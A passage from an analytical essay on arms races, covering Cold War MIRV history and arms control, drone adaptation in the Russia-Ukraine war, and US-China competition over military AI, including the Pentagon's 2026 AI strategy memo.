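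Real strikes would also be less reliable than those in the table. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, two aimed at the same silo have a 91 percent chance. About 90 of the 1,000 silos would then survive, with 270 warheads in them.

Submarines reduced the problem much more than warheads missing their targets did. Each American submarine carried 16 missiles, so ten submarines at sea with ten-warhead missiles would have had 1,600 warheads that an attack on silos could not destroy. The CIA estimated in 1980 that American forces other than land missiles could still destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value, so even a successful attack on American silos would have left the country open to devastating retaliation.

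American hawks answered that a president who had lost his land missiles might not retaliate at all. Submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to hit silos, so he could only strike cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. A common claim in the late 1970s was that as few as 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 percent of America's land missiles. At ten warheads each, they would carry 2,100 warheads, almost exactly two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

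Podvig concludes that this "window of vulnerability" never existed. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets half the time, but Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force had only just reached by 1991 the capability American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. Much of his data comes from the papers of one Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, but these include flight test results. The tests covered a shorter distance than a real attack would have, so the missiles' true accuracy was probably even worse.

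Soviet land missiles were more vulnerable than American ones. In 1979 about 40 percent of Soviet silos had little protection against a nearby nuclear blast, and the Soviet Union could expect only about 300 of its 1,400 land missiles to survive an American first strike. It responded with missiles on trucks and trains, which cost far more to run than silos. The United States built the MX, a very accurate missile with ten warheads, in response to the threat it imagined to its own missiles. After years of argument about where to hide the MX, it put the missile in ordinary silos in 1986, where two Soviet warheads could destroy an MX and all ten of its warheads.

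### Why the first arms agreement left MIRVs out

The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, came in May 1972. It capped missile launchers at levels that favoured the Soviet Union, with 1,607 land launchers to the United States' 1,054 and 740 submarine launchers to 656. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

A MIRV ban would have been easiest to check before 1970. Radars and other sensors can observe a MIRVed missile's test flights, but once the missile is in service, its warheads sit under a nose cone in a closed silo, and satellites can photograph only the silo. American intelligence agencies reported as early as July 1968 that they could detect MIRV flight tests but could not tell MIRVed missiles from ordinary ones once they were deployed. A ban on testing could therefore work without inspectors, but only if it began before either side had tested enough to trust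 the weapon.

Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, proposed such a freeze in 1969, called "Stop-Where-We-Are". The United States had by then flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more within a year. Smith's agency also warned that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heaviest missiles by 1978, for a total of 3,200 warheads on 400 missiles. Nixon forbade Smith to present the freeze to the Soviet negotiators.

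The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals for a MIRV ban in April 1970. The American draft banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviet draft banned production and deployment but allowed testing, and it required no inspections. The United States had nearly finished testing and the Soviet Union had not started, so each draft protected the position of the side that wrote it. Kieninger finds that Kissinger added the inspections knowing that Moscow would refuse them, although his own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without them. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whom Kissinger teased for suggesting a ban on something the Soviet Union didn't have and the United States did.

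Nixon and Kissinger had a reason to keep MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while the United States was adding none, and putting more warheads on each missile was the cheapest way to compensate. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's freeze. The American government never tried to find out because, in the terms of the payoff table, it expected to gain more from racing alone.

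Kissinger later publicly regretted this. In December 1974 he said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970, and in 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. William Hyland, a former member of Nixon's National Security Council staff, later called the decision "truly fateful" and harmful to American security. But Kissinger could hardly claim ignorance, since, according to Arms Control Wonk, he had written to Nixon in July 1970 to explain how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American land-based missiles.

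### A counting rule, and a ban that never took effect

Negotiators eventually found a way to limit warheads that nobody could see. Under the SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever it actually carried. Each side could watch the other's tests to learn which types had MIRVs, then count the launchers for those types from space. In 1983 the Soviet Union had 308 missiles of its heaviest type. Of these, 278 carried ten warheads each and 30 carried a single very large one, but all 308 counted as MIRVed under the rule.

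The rule overcounted MIRVed missiles, so a country that wanted a few single-warhead missiles of a MIRVed type had to use part of its MIRV allowance for them. In return, neither side had to let foreign inspectors look inside its missiles. To cheat, a country would have had to put MIRVs on a type of missile it had never tested with them, and few generals would have relied on such a missile in a nuclear war.

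The limit was easy to check but loose. In 1974 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford had agreed on 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, and SALT II allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles. With ten warheads on each missile, SALT II would permit 12,000 warheads. The Senate never approved the treaty, partly because of the fears that MIRVs had created. South Asian Voices' *The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting on the U.S.-Soviet Strategic Relationship* notes that opponents cited the vulnerability of American land missiles to Soviet MIRVs as a main reason to reject it.

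In January 1993 the United States and Russia went further and signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines. This fits the first-strike arithmetic, since an attacker can't target a submarine it can't find. Russia's parliament delayed its approval until 2000 and attached conditions about missile defence. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, and the ban never took effect. Arbatov and Dvorkin wrote that, as of 2016, land-based missiles with MIRVs still carried most of Russia's strategic warheads. China had also begun deploying such missiles.

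### Did the build-up pay off anyway?

Some historians think the United States spent its money well. Brendan Green and Austin Long, also in the collection by Krepon and colleagues, argue that American leaders had sound diplomatic reasons for wanting MIRVs and more accurate missiles. Nixon feared that West Germany would drift away from the Western alliance if the United States stopped modernising while the Soviet Union continued. Kissinger believed that the Soviet Union bargained only when the United States had weapons programmes under way that it could offer to limit.

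Green and Long's records show what American officials believed, so they are weaker evidence of how Soviet leaders responded. The bargaining went poorly. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that in March 1974 Brezhnev offered to let the United States have 1,100 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,000. Kissinger thought that edge was too small and asked for more. The two sides agreed on equal numbers that November, though according to Kieninger, Brezhnev had insisted on equality in March as well. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration offered to give up the MX in exchange for limits on the heaviest Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union refused. A country that expects to trade away a lead has to do so before its rival catches up, and Nixon and Kissinger waited too long.

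The better case that MIRVs gave the United States bargaining power rests on the later agreements, since the Soviet Union accepted deep cuts in START I in 1991. Yet *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side used its own idea of "strategic stability" to promote the cuts that suited it. American pressure may well have shaped those terms, but it is hard to give MIRVs in particular much of the credit, because they had been deployed twenty years earlier and much else had changed.

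Another argument is that the race exhausted the Soviet economy. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* examines the claim by William Wohlforth and his co-authors that economic decline was the main reason Mikhail Gorbachev changed foreign policy in the late 1980s. They date the downturn to the mid-1970s, just as the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs. But the programme was only beginning then, and MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads. Podvig finds that the Soviet build-up followed plans from around 1970 and the momentum of the country's own arms industry, with little sign that American programmes determined its size. The mobile missiles are better evidence of economic strain, because the Soviet Union built them to survive accurate American warheads. Even so, no one has shown that they turned economic decline into collapse.

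### What carries over to AI

The timing problem also applies to AI. A limit on a new weapon is easiest to check before anyone has finished testing it, but that is also when the leader has most to gain from refusing. The MIRV case also suggests that a leader should consider what its rival could do with the same invention. Targeting software, for example, is worth more to the army with more drones.

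The first-strike arithmetic applies to any weapon that can destroy more than the attacker uses up, provided it acts before the victim can respond. AI could also bring back the original nuclear version by making submarines or mobile missiles much easier to find, because countries would then lose the forces that made a first strike pointless. Navies have hidden submarines for decades, so this may never happen, but fear of it could be enough to start a build-up, as it was in the 1970s.

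The counting rule would work poorly for military AI. It depended on warheads being physical objects that a country could not trust without test flights over thousands of kilometres, which its rival could observe. Software cannot be counted in the same way, and a developer can test it out of sight in a simulator or on a closed range, so checking it needs different methods. Negotiators could still try to count by type and treat every drone that can run such software as autonomous. That would include most drones with a camera and a modern processor, and armies that rely on them would be unlikely to agree.

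## Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war: how long an advantage lasts when both sides adapt

Russia and Ukraine have fought with drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and each has copied or countered what the other fielded. Their war is the best available test of what happens when two rivals deploy military AI at the same time. Where the dates are known, one side's lead lasted from about three months to almost a year. One of these leads helped Russia win a campaign, but none has decided the war.

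The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that hobbyists originally built for racing. It carries an explosive, and the pilot steers it into the target by watching video from its camera.

### Moves and countermoves

| Move | Who fielded it first | The other side's response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV attack drones | Ukraine | Russia copied them and raised production | No firm date |
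| Jamming | Unclear; Russia was jamming by 2022 | Both sides jammed heavily by 2024 | No firm date |
| Changing radio frequencies | Unclear; Ukraine had some frequency-hopping drones by summer 2024 | Unclear | About two years after early Russian jamming |
| AI guidance in the last stretch of flight | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine showed its own in March 2024 | 3 to 9 months |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, spring 2024, and at scale from August | Ukraine unveiled its own cable spool in February 2025 | 6 months from use at scale, up to 11 from first use |
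| Drones that choose their own targets | Russia, early 2025 | Ukraine reported a first trial in May 2025 | A few months |
| Interceptor drones | Unclear; Ukraine uses them against long-range drones | Russia is buying more jet drones, which are harder to stop | No firm date |

The dates of the early moves are the least certain. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield, Ukraine is racing* (2025) credits Ukraine with the early use of FPV drones, which Russia then copied, but gives no dates. Jamming followed because pilots control these drones by radio, and a jammer can drown out their commands by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes how jamming affected the American company Skydio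 in 2022. Its older drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming ruined its reputation among Ukrainian troops. Over the next two years, Skydio staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing a model that could resist jamming.

Russia was first to use machine vision, which lets a drone store the image of a target and follow it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says this began with the Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023. But the Lancet-3 was unreliable. In a January 2024 video, it locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russia therefore had little advantage to lose when Ukraine demonstrated a similar system that March.

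Both sides then turned to fibre-optic drones, a much simpler answer to jamming. Each drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* says that Russia began using them in the spring of 2024 and that Ukraine at first saw no need for them. According to Russian sources in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), the main Russian model was first used in combat on 13 August 2024. By then Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and Kyiv Post reported that their jammers had made ordinary Russian drones useless there.

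Ukraine unveiled its own cable spool about six months later, but getting fibre-optic drones to most units took much longer. In March 2025 a Ukrainian commander estimated that one drone unit in ten was using them effectively. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has also adopted the technology, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

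### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that flies a drone through the last part of its attack. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and then the software takes over. In a similar product from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as the target moves. The hardware is a camera and a small computer board, and the company puts the price at $50 to $100.

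Once the software locks on to a target, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot, so jamming that link doesn't stop it. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with a jammer that covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away can cross that zone on its own, covering the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The software also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends, and video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which is long enough to miss a moving truck.

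Terminal guidance can't help a drone that never gets within sight of a target. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line as well as beside targets, so pilots were losing contact soon after launch. VGI-9 partly solves this with a cruise control mode that holds the drone's speed, height and direction until it leaves the jammed area. A fibre-optic drone avoids the problem, but its spool of cable makes it bigger, slower and easier to shoot down. The cable also leads back to the pilot, and CEPA reports that a Ukrainian unit once followed the cables to a Russian drone base and struck it.

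### Hit rates with and without guidance

Nobody has published a controlled comparison from combat. The usual figures come from interviews, one official's prediction and a trial on a test range.

| Origin of the figures | Without guidance | With guidance | What they rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
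| A Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | The second figure was a prediction |
| Ukrainian trial, September 2026 | Not tested | At least two hits in three attempts, for six of seven companies | A test range with a moving target |

CSIS did not measure the rates itself, and some of its interviewees sell guidance systems. The official's figures, which Reuters first reported and The Christian Science Monitor repeated, were for FPV units already affected by jamming. The 2026 trial was the most demanding test of the software. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. But on a test range, no enemy is trying to hide the vehicle or shoot down the drone.

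Some users were unimpressed with onboard AI. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told Ukrainian media that it was still "raw" and worked poorly on short-range drones. National Security Journal quotes a critic who would "rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI" because the extra chips and cameras cost so much.

This critic and the CSIS interviewees could both be right. With three ordinary drones, a pilot who hits 15 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of at least one hit, while a pilot who hits 40 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance. A single guided drone has a 75 percent chance on CSIS's figures. Guidance therefore helps most in armies that are short of skilled pilots. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

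### Casualties, production and ground

Ukraine's defence ministry recorded more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them against soldiers, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*. Drones accounted for more than 80 percent of the confirmed targets Ukraine destroyed. In roughly the first half of 2026, the count was already above 800,000 and drones' share of hits had passed 90 percent, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that around 167,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or seriously wounded in the same period. By September, when he was out of office, he had put drones' share at 95 percent, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

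These are shares of hits, not of casualties, and they come from one side in the war. They probably overstate the role of drones, because a drone films its own strike and an artillery shell doesn't. Ukrainian units also have a strong reason to record every hit, because each confirmed hit earns them points they can exchange for drones and other equipment. *Engines of war* cites a lower estimate from the British think tank RUSI, which attributes 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to short-range drones. Even that share would make them the most destructive weapon of the war.

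Drone production has grown quickly. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. It estimates that it built about 4.5 million in 2025 (Info.sk, *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne*, 2026). Russia also makes millions of drones, though reliable totals are harder to find. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that internal Russian documents show Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and other attack drones in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026).

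Kursk is the clearest case of a drone lead that helped move the front. Russia concentrated its new fibre-optic drones there and used them to attack the few roads that supplied the Ukrainian force. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, calculates that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, after seven months. Russia also had North Korean troops and heavy guided bombs in Kursk, so the drones don't explain the whole result. But a Ukrainian medic who served there told The Kyiv Independent that the drones had watched every supply route and that logistics "just collapsed".

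Whether that counts as a lasting advantage depends on the period measured. In the payoff table, a lead has to cover more than half of the period to beat mutual restraint. Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones covered about six of the seven months of the Kursk campaign, but only about a tenth of the war up to September 2026. After the lead was gone, Russia kept the ground it had retaken, so a short lead can have permanent effects if it comes at the right moment.

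Elsewhere the front has moved slowly. UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026) says that a Ukrainian offensive in the Kharkiv region, which soldiers described that November, retook 14 villages and 204 square kilometres, about 0.03 percent of Ukraine's territory.

### How far full autonomy has spread

In most attacks by drones with AI, a person has chosen the target and the software only completes the attack, though press reports often describe any such drone as autonomous. In November 2025, for example, a Ukrainian pilot selected what was probably a Russian tank, and the drone struck it after losing its radio link. Both armies now use this kind of guidance routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold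 This Year, MoD Says*.

Guided drones are still a minority. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent of its drones. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the army wanted them to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025. The army apparently fell short, since Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) finds no reliable count but says that drones with AI functions seem to be a small percentage of the millions deployed. Meanwhile, cheap fibre-optic drones had solved much of the problem that guidance was meant to solve.

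In early 2025, Russia reportedly fielded a drone that chooses its own targets, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and the versions they recovered late that year had no equipment for contacting an operator. The Institute for the Study of War describes what may be the same model, and says Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025, in groups of two to six. At that rate Russia would use 11,000 to 18,000 a year, a tiny share of all the drones it uses.

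On 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent about six drones without radio links towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, says that the software on one of the drones selected the target by itself. This was probably a group of propane tanks, since the developers had trained the software to identify them. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three civilians. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon considers the strike less autonomous because people had chosen the petrol station and the software picked only the exact point to hit. They disagree about whether "the target" was the station or the tanks. Under the Pentagon's definition, the case for calling the drone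 autonomous is strong if it could have chosen among several objects in the area.

Ukraine's position is also less clear than its officials suggest. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that people remain significantly involved in every deployed system, especially in choosing targets. But one of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that Ukraine's long-range drones regularly use AI to select and recognise targets when the operator is too far away to react in time. Autonomy is at an earlier stage in ground robots. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) described a test as the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot, but the system tested was for navigation.

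By late 2026, software routinely finished attacks that people had started, but only a small number of drones looked for targets themselves. The Zaporizhzhia error harmed Ukrainian civilians, not the army that launched the drone. The war offers little evidence about accidents that start wars, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

### What happens when both sides add more

When both sides add equal numbers of a weapon, the advantage can shift from one to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many kinds of conflict, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

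Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a front has ten points where an attack could come, and define one unit as the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With equal forces, their formula gives these results.

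| Force on each side | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the defender has only 0.1 at every point, so an attacker who concentrates everything at one point loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. When each side has five, the defender has 0.5 at every point, enough to stop the largest force the attacker can fit there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage defensive saturation.

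The land war in Ukraine seems to fit the lower half of the table. Both armies have enough drones to watch and strike most approaches to the front, so a force that gathers for an attack is soon visible. The Kharkiv offensive is consistent with this, because Ukraine imposed a media blackout and used Abrams tanks to mislead the Russians about its plans. The attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also depends on surprise. But they built the model for troops, and drones differ because they help the defender but also help an attacker hit the defender's positions and supplies, as Russian drones did in Kursk.

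Long-range attacks on cities differ in that more drones can get through even when defences grow as fast as the attack. In a missile defence model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the same happens with missiles because each interceptor has a fixed probability of stopping its missile. Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of Russia's jet drones in September 2026. At that rate, 45 out of 100 would get through, and 450 out of 1,000, even if Ukraine had also multiplied its defences by ten. To keep damage from rising, Ukraine would need more interceptors per drone or better ones. Slower drones are easier to stop. In a mass attack earlier in 2026, Ukraine reported shooting down 636 drones while 20 reached their targets.

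Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that defensive drones could eventually saturate the air around the site they protect, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn. Interceptors in Ukraine don't yet work that way, although some can now follow an incoming drone by themselves once an operator has locked on to it. So the same growth in drone numbers may be strengthening the defence at the front while making cities harder to protect.

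### Near equals, and the speed of adaptation

A stalemate between two closely matched drone forces may be weak evidence of what a much larger lead would do. Russia and Ukraine buy many of the same parts, including Chinese fibre-optic cable and Nvidia's small computers, and neither has had a weapon that the other couldn't copy. In Kursk, one side briefly had something the other lacked and the front moved, which supports this objection.

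The invasion model suggests that a lead in quality can still help an attacker when a lead in numbers no longer does. Before saturation, an attacker with twice the defender's force gets more troops through than one with equal force. At saturation, it gets none through, however large its force, because no more troops can fit at one point. But if better technology let the attacker win without outnumbering the defender two to one, then with five units on each side, 2.5 would break through instead of none. A state hoping to win with AI would therefore need a lead in something its rival couldn't quickly match, not just more of the same drones.

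War also speeds up copying. Ukraine had shot down one of Russia's new fibre-optic drones by September 2024, within about a month of their reported first use, and could then examine the wreckage. Rivals rarely get that chance in peacetime, so a lead might last for years before a war but shrink quickly once fighting begins.

Many analysts think the lasting advantage comes from adapting and producing faster than the enemy, even if no single lead lasts. Suppose each side introduces one important new weapon a year, and one side takes three months to copy the other's while its rival takes nine. The faster side then has an exclusive weapon for nine months of each year, and the slower side has one for three.

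Some evidence suggests that Ukraine has such an edge. Its software, such as the Delta battle-management system, collects data from drones and other sensors across the army, which should help Ukraine train new AI models. Its manufacturers also work closely with front-line units. CSIS found that enemies could copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption made Ukraine's software much harder to copy. Russia had not encrypted the code on the Zaporizhzhia drone, so investigators could read it and see what the drone had been trained to attack. But encryption protects only a particular program, and Ukrainian companies build much of their software on open-source models that Russian engineers can also download.

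Ukraine has not stayed ahead of Russia, despite its reputation as the quicker innovator. Russia was first with machine vision, fibre-optic control and, apparently, drones that choose their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War warned in 2025 that the Kremlin's attempts to centralise drone development could slow it down, but Russia was also spending heavily on drone companies and planning its own version of a joint battlefield network. A country can copy the methods that let its rival adapt quickly, but they are harder to copy than hardware. Of all the advantages in this war, the ability to get a working idea to most of the army within months looks most likely to last.

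## The United States and China build up against each other

The United States and China are not fighting each other, so neither can test its weapons against the other's or take apart the wreckage. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, describes American, Chinese and Russian agents studying one another's factory lines, military displays and arms deals instead. Budgets are secret and many programmes are still in research, so it is unclear who is ahead.

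### Who is responding to whom

In September 2025 China showed several models of drone designed to fly into battle alongside piloted fighter jets at a military parade in Beijing. The Decoder reports that underwater drones and unmanned ground vehicles also took part. According to three American officials, the Pentagon concluded that its own programme for unmanned combat aircraft was lagging behind China's, and officials pushed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making a similar-looking aircraft called Fury at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

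The parade probably does more to explain the hurry to start production than the decision to build the aircraft. Anduril was due to start production in about June 2026 anyway, and a company can hardly design a combat aircraft and build a factory for it in nine months. The Pentagon also can't tell from a parade whether the drones would work in combat, and it could be misled, as it once was by Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

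Reporting by Defense One (2026) and DefenseScoop (2026) fills in more of the American side.

| Date | Country | Step | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | Launches Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones | To counter China |
| September 2025 | China | Shows unmanned combat aircraft in Beijing | Not stated |
| Late 2025 | United States | Folds Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Slow progress and criticism from Congress |
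| January 2026 | United States | Adopts a military AI strategy built around speed | A "race" against unnamed adversaries |
| March 2026 | United States | Fury production begins early | To close the gap with China |
| March 2026 | China | Military writers pay more attention to AI in combat | Probably American operations in Iran |
| April 2026 | United States | Asks Congress to raise the new group's budget from $226 million to $54.6 billion | Partly the drone fighting in Ukraine |
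| September 2026 | United States | Announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | The example of Ukraine |

China prompted only some of these steps. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said that Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command still needs legislation and that the Pentagon hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027. A four-star officer would lead it, with powers like those of a separate armed service. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways for frontline units to develop equipment directly with engineers and entrepreneurs.

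Most of the steps listed are American because the US government debates its plans and budgets in public. China may have taken just as many steps in response to the United States without announcing them.

### What the Chinese military wants from AI

Procurement documents reveal more about China's aims than military parades do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with an AI model and consulted the Chinese text during their analysis.

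Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. The first adds modern machinery, the second adds networks and data, and the third, "intelligentization", adds AI. The PLA's main theory of how to win is "system destruction warfare". The PLA would paralyse an enemy's whole force by striking the communications, sensors and command systems that hold it together, rather than destroying its ships and aircraft one by one. AI would help find the weak points.

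Many of the requests fit this theory. The PLA asked for better ways to detect American ships and submarines and for technology to counter American satellites. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA wants decision-support software too, which it hopes can make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

Most of the requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. They show what the PLA wanted to try in 2023 and 2024 but don't establish what it can do now, and they leave out anything classified. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so outsiders have less evidence to study.

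PLA writers are keen on AI but worried about it. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and newspapers related to the PLA. They found that the PLA wants AI to connect its sensors and weapons more closely, but that many decision-makers have begun to recognise that this could create new vulnerabilities an enemy could exploit. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, describe Chinese articles that praise AI for speeding up decisions, some of which also warn that repeated errors could destroy trust in the software and undermine commanders.

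On 11 March 2026 China's defence ministry criticised the use of AI in lethal decisions and said humans must keep control. Morris and his co-authors call this hypocritical, given what the PLA is building. That may be right, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still arm.

China can also draw on its commercial AI. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) find that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek's models into the whole chain from surveillance to command, though some Chinese institutions doubt their military value. Actual orders seem few. Reuters, cited by Taiwan News (2025), found DeepSeek in about a dozen PLA-linked requests in 2025, compared with more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA had published in the previous two years.

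### The case for speed

Hegseth argued for racing in a six-page memo dated 9 January 2026, which sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The unclassified text does not name China.

Hegseth argues from the pace of commercial AI, which makes models out of date within months. The United States leads in chips, AI models and private investment, and it has two decades of data from combat operations. Hegseth thinks this lead is worth little unless the armed forces use it. A force that fields new software quickly learns sooner what works, and it can release the next version before the enemy has adapted to the last one. He therefore wants the Pentagon to treat learning speed and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He concludes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

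This argument is stronger than a promise of permanent superiority because, like the case for Ukraine's speed of adaptation, it holds even if each lead is short. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, adds that the United States, China and Russia are all building AI weapons as a deterrent, so falling behind could invite an attack.

In his memo, Hegseth orders seven "pace-setting projects", each of which must be demonstrated for the first time within six months. One will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to help plan campaigns and strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A third will give commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.

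| Area | What Hegseth orders | Check that becomes weaker |
|---|---|---|
| New AI models | Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | Time to test each model before use |
| Testing, certification and permission to run on military networks | Treat any that inhibit rapid fielding as "blockers"; a monthly board can waive requirements not set by law | Internal safety and security rules |
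| Data | Justify within seven days any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | Each agency's control over its own data |
| Contracts | Add "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days | Limits that suppliers place on their products |
| Exercises | Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Commanders' freedom to decide that AI isn't ready |

Some checks remain. The board can't waive requirements set by law, and Hegseth said that the department will use AI "securely and within the laws", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But in the same speech, Hegseth said that he now treated barriers such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

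The memo doesn't estimate how much harm imperfect alignment could do, so a reader can't check the claim that delay is worse. Its own logic also gives a reason to keep testing, since a force can't learn quickly from failures it doesn't notice or understand. Some tests are surely needlessly slow, but a board that mainly measures speed will struggle to tell them from tests that catch dangerous faults.

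The combat data may also be less useful than Hegseth suggests. The United States spent most of those two decades fighting insurgents and terrorist groups, so the data probably contain few examples of modern warships, submarines or air defences trying to hide.

Hegseth's contract rule led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon under terms that restricted their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Anthropic refused to replace those terms with "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified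 networks. One supplier's limits therefore do little to restrain an arms race, because the government can buy from others, although replacing a model inside a classified system takes a lot of work.

### What the war with Iran shows

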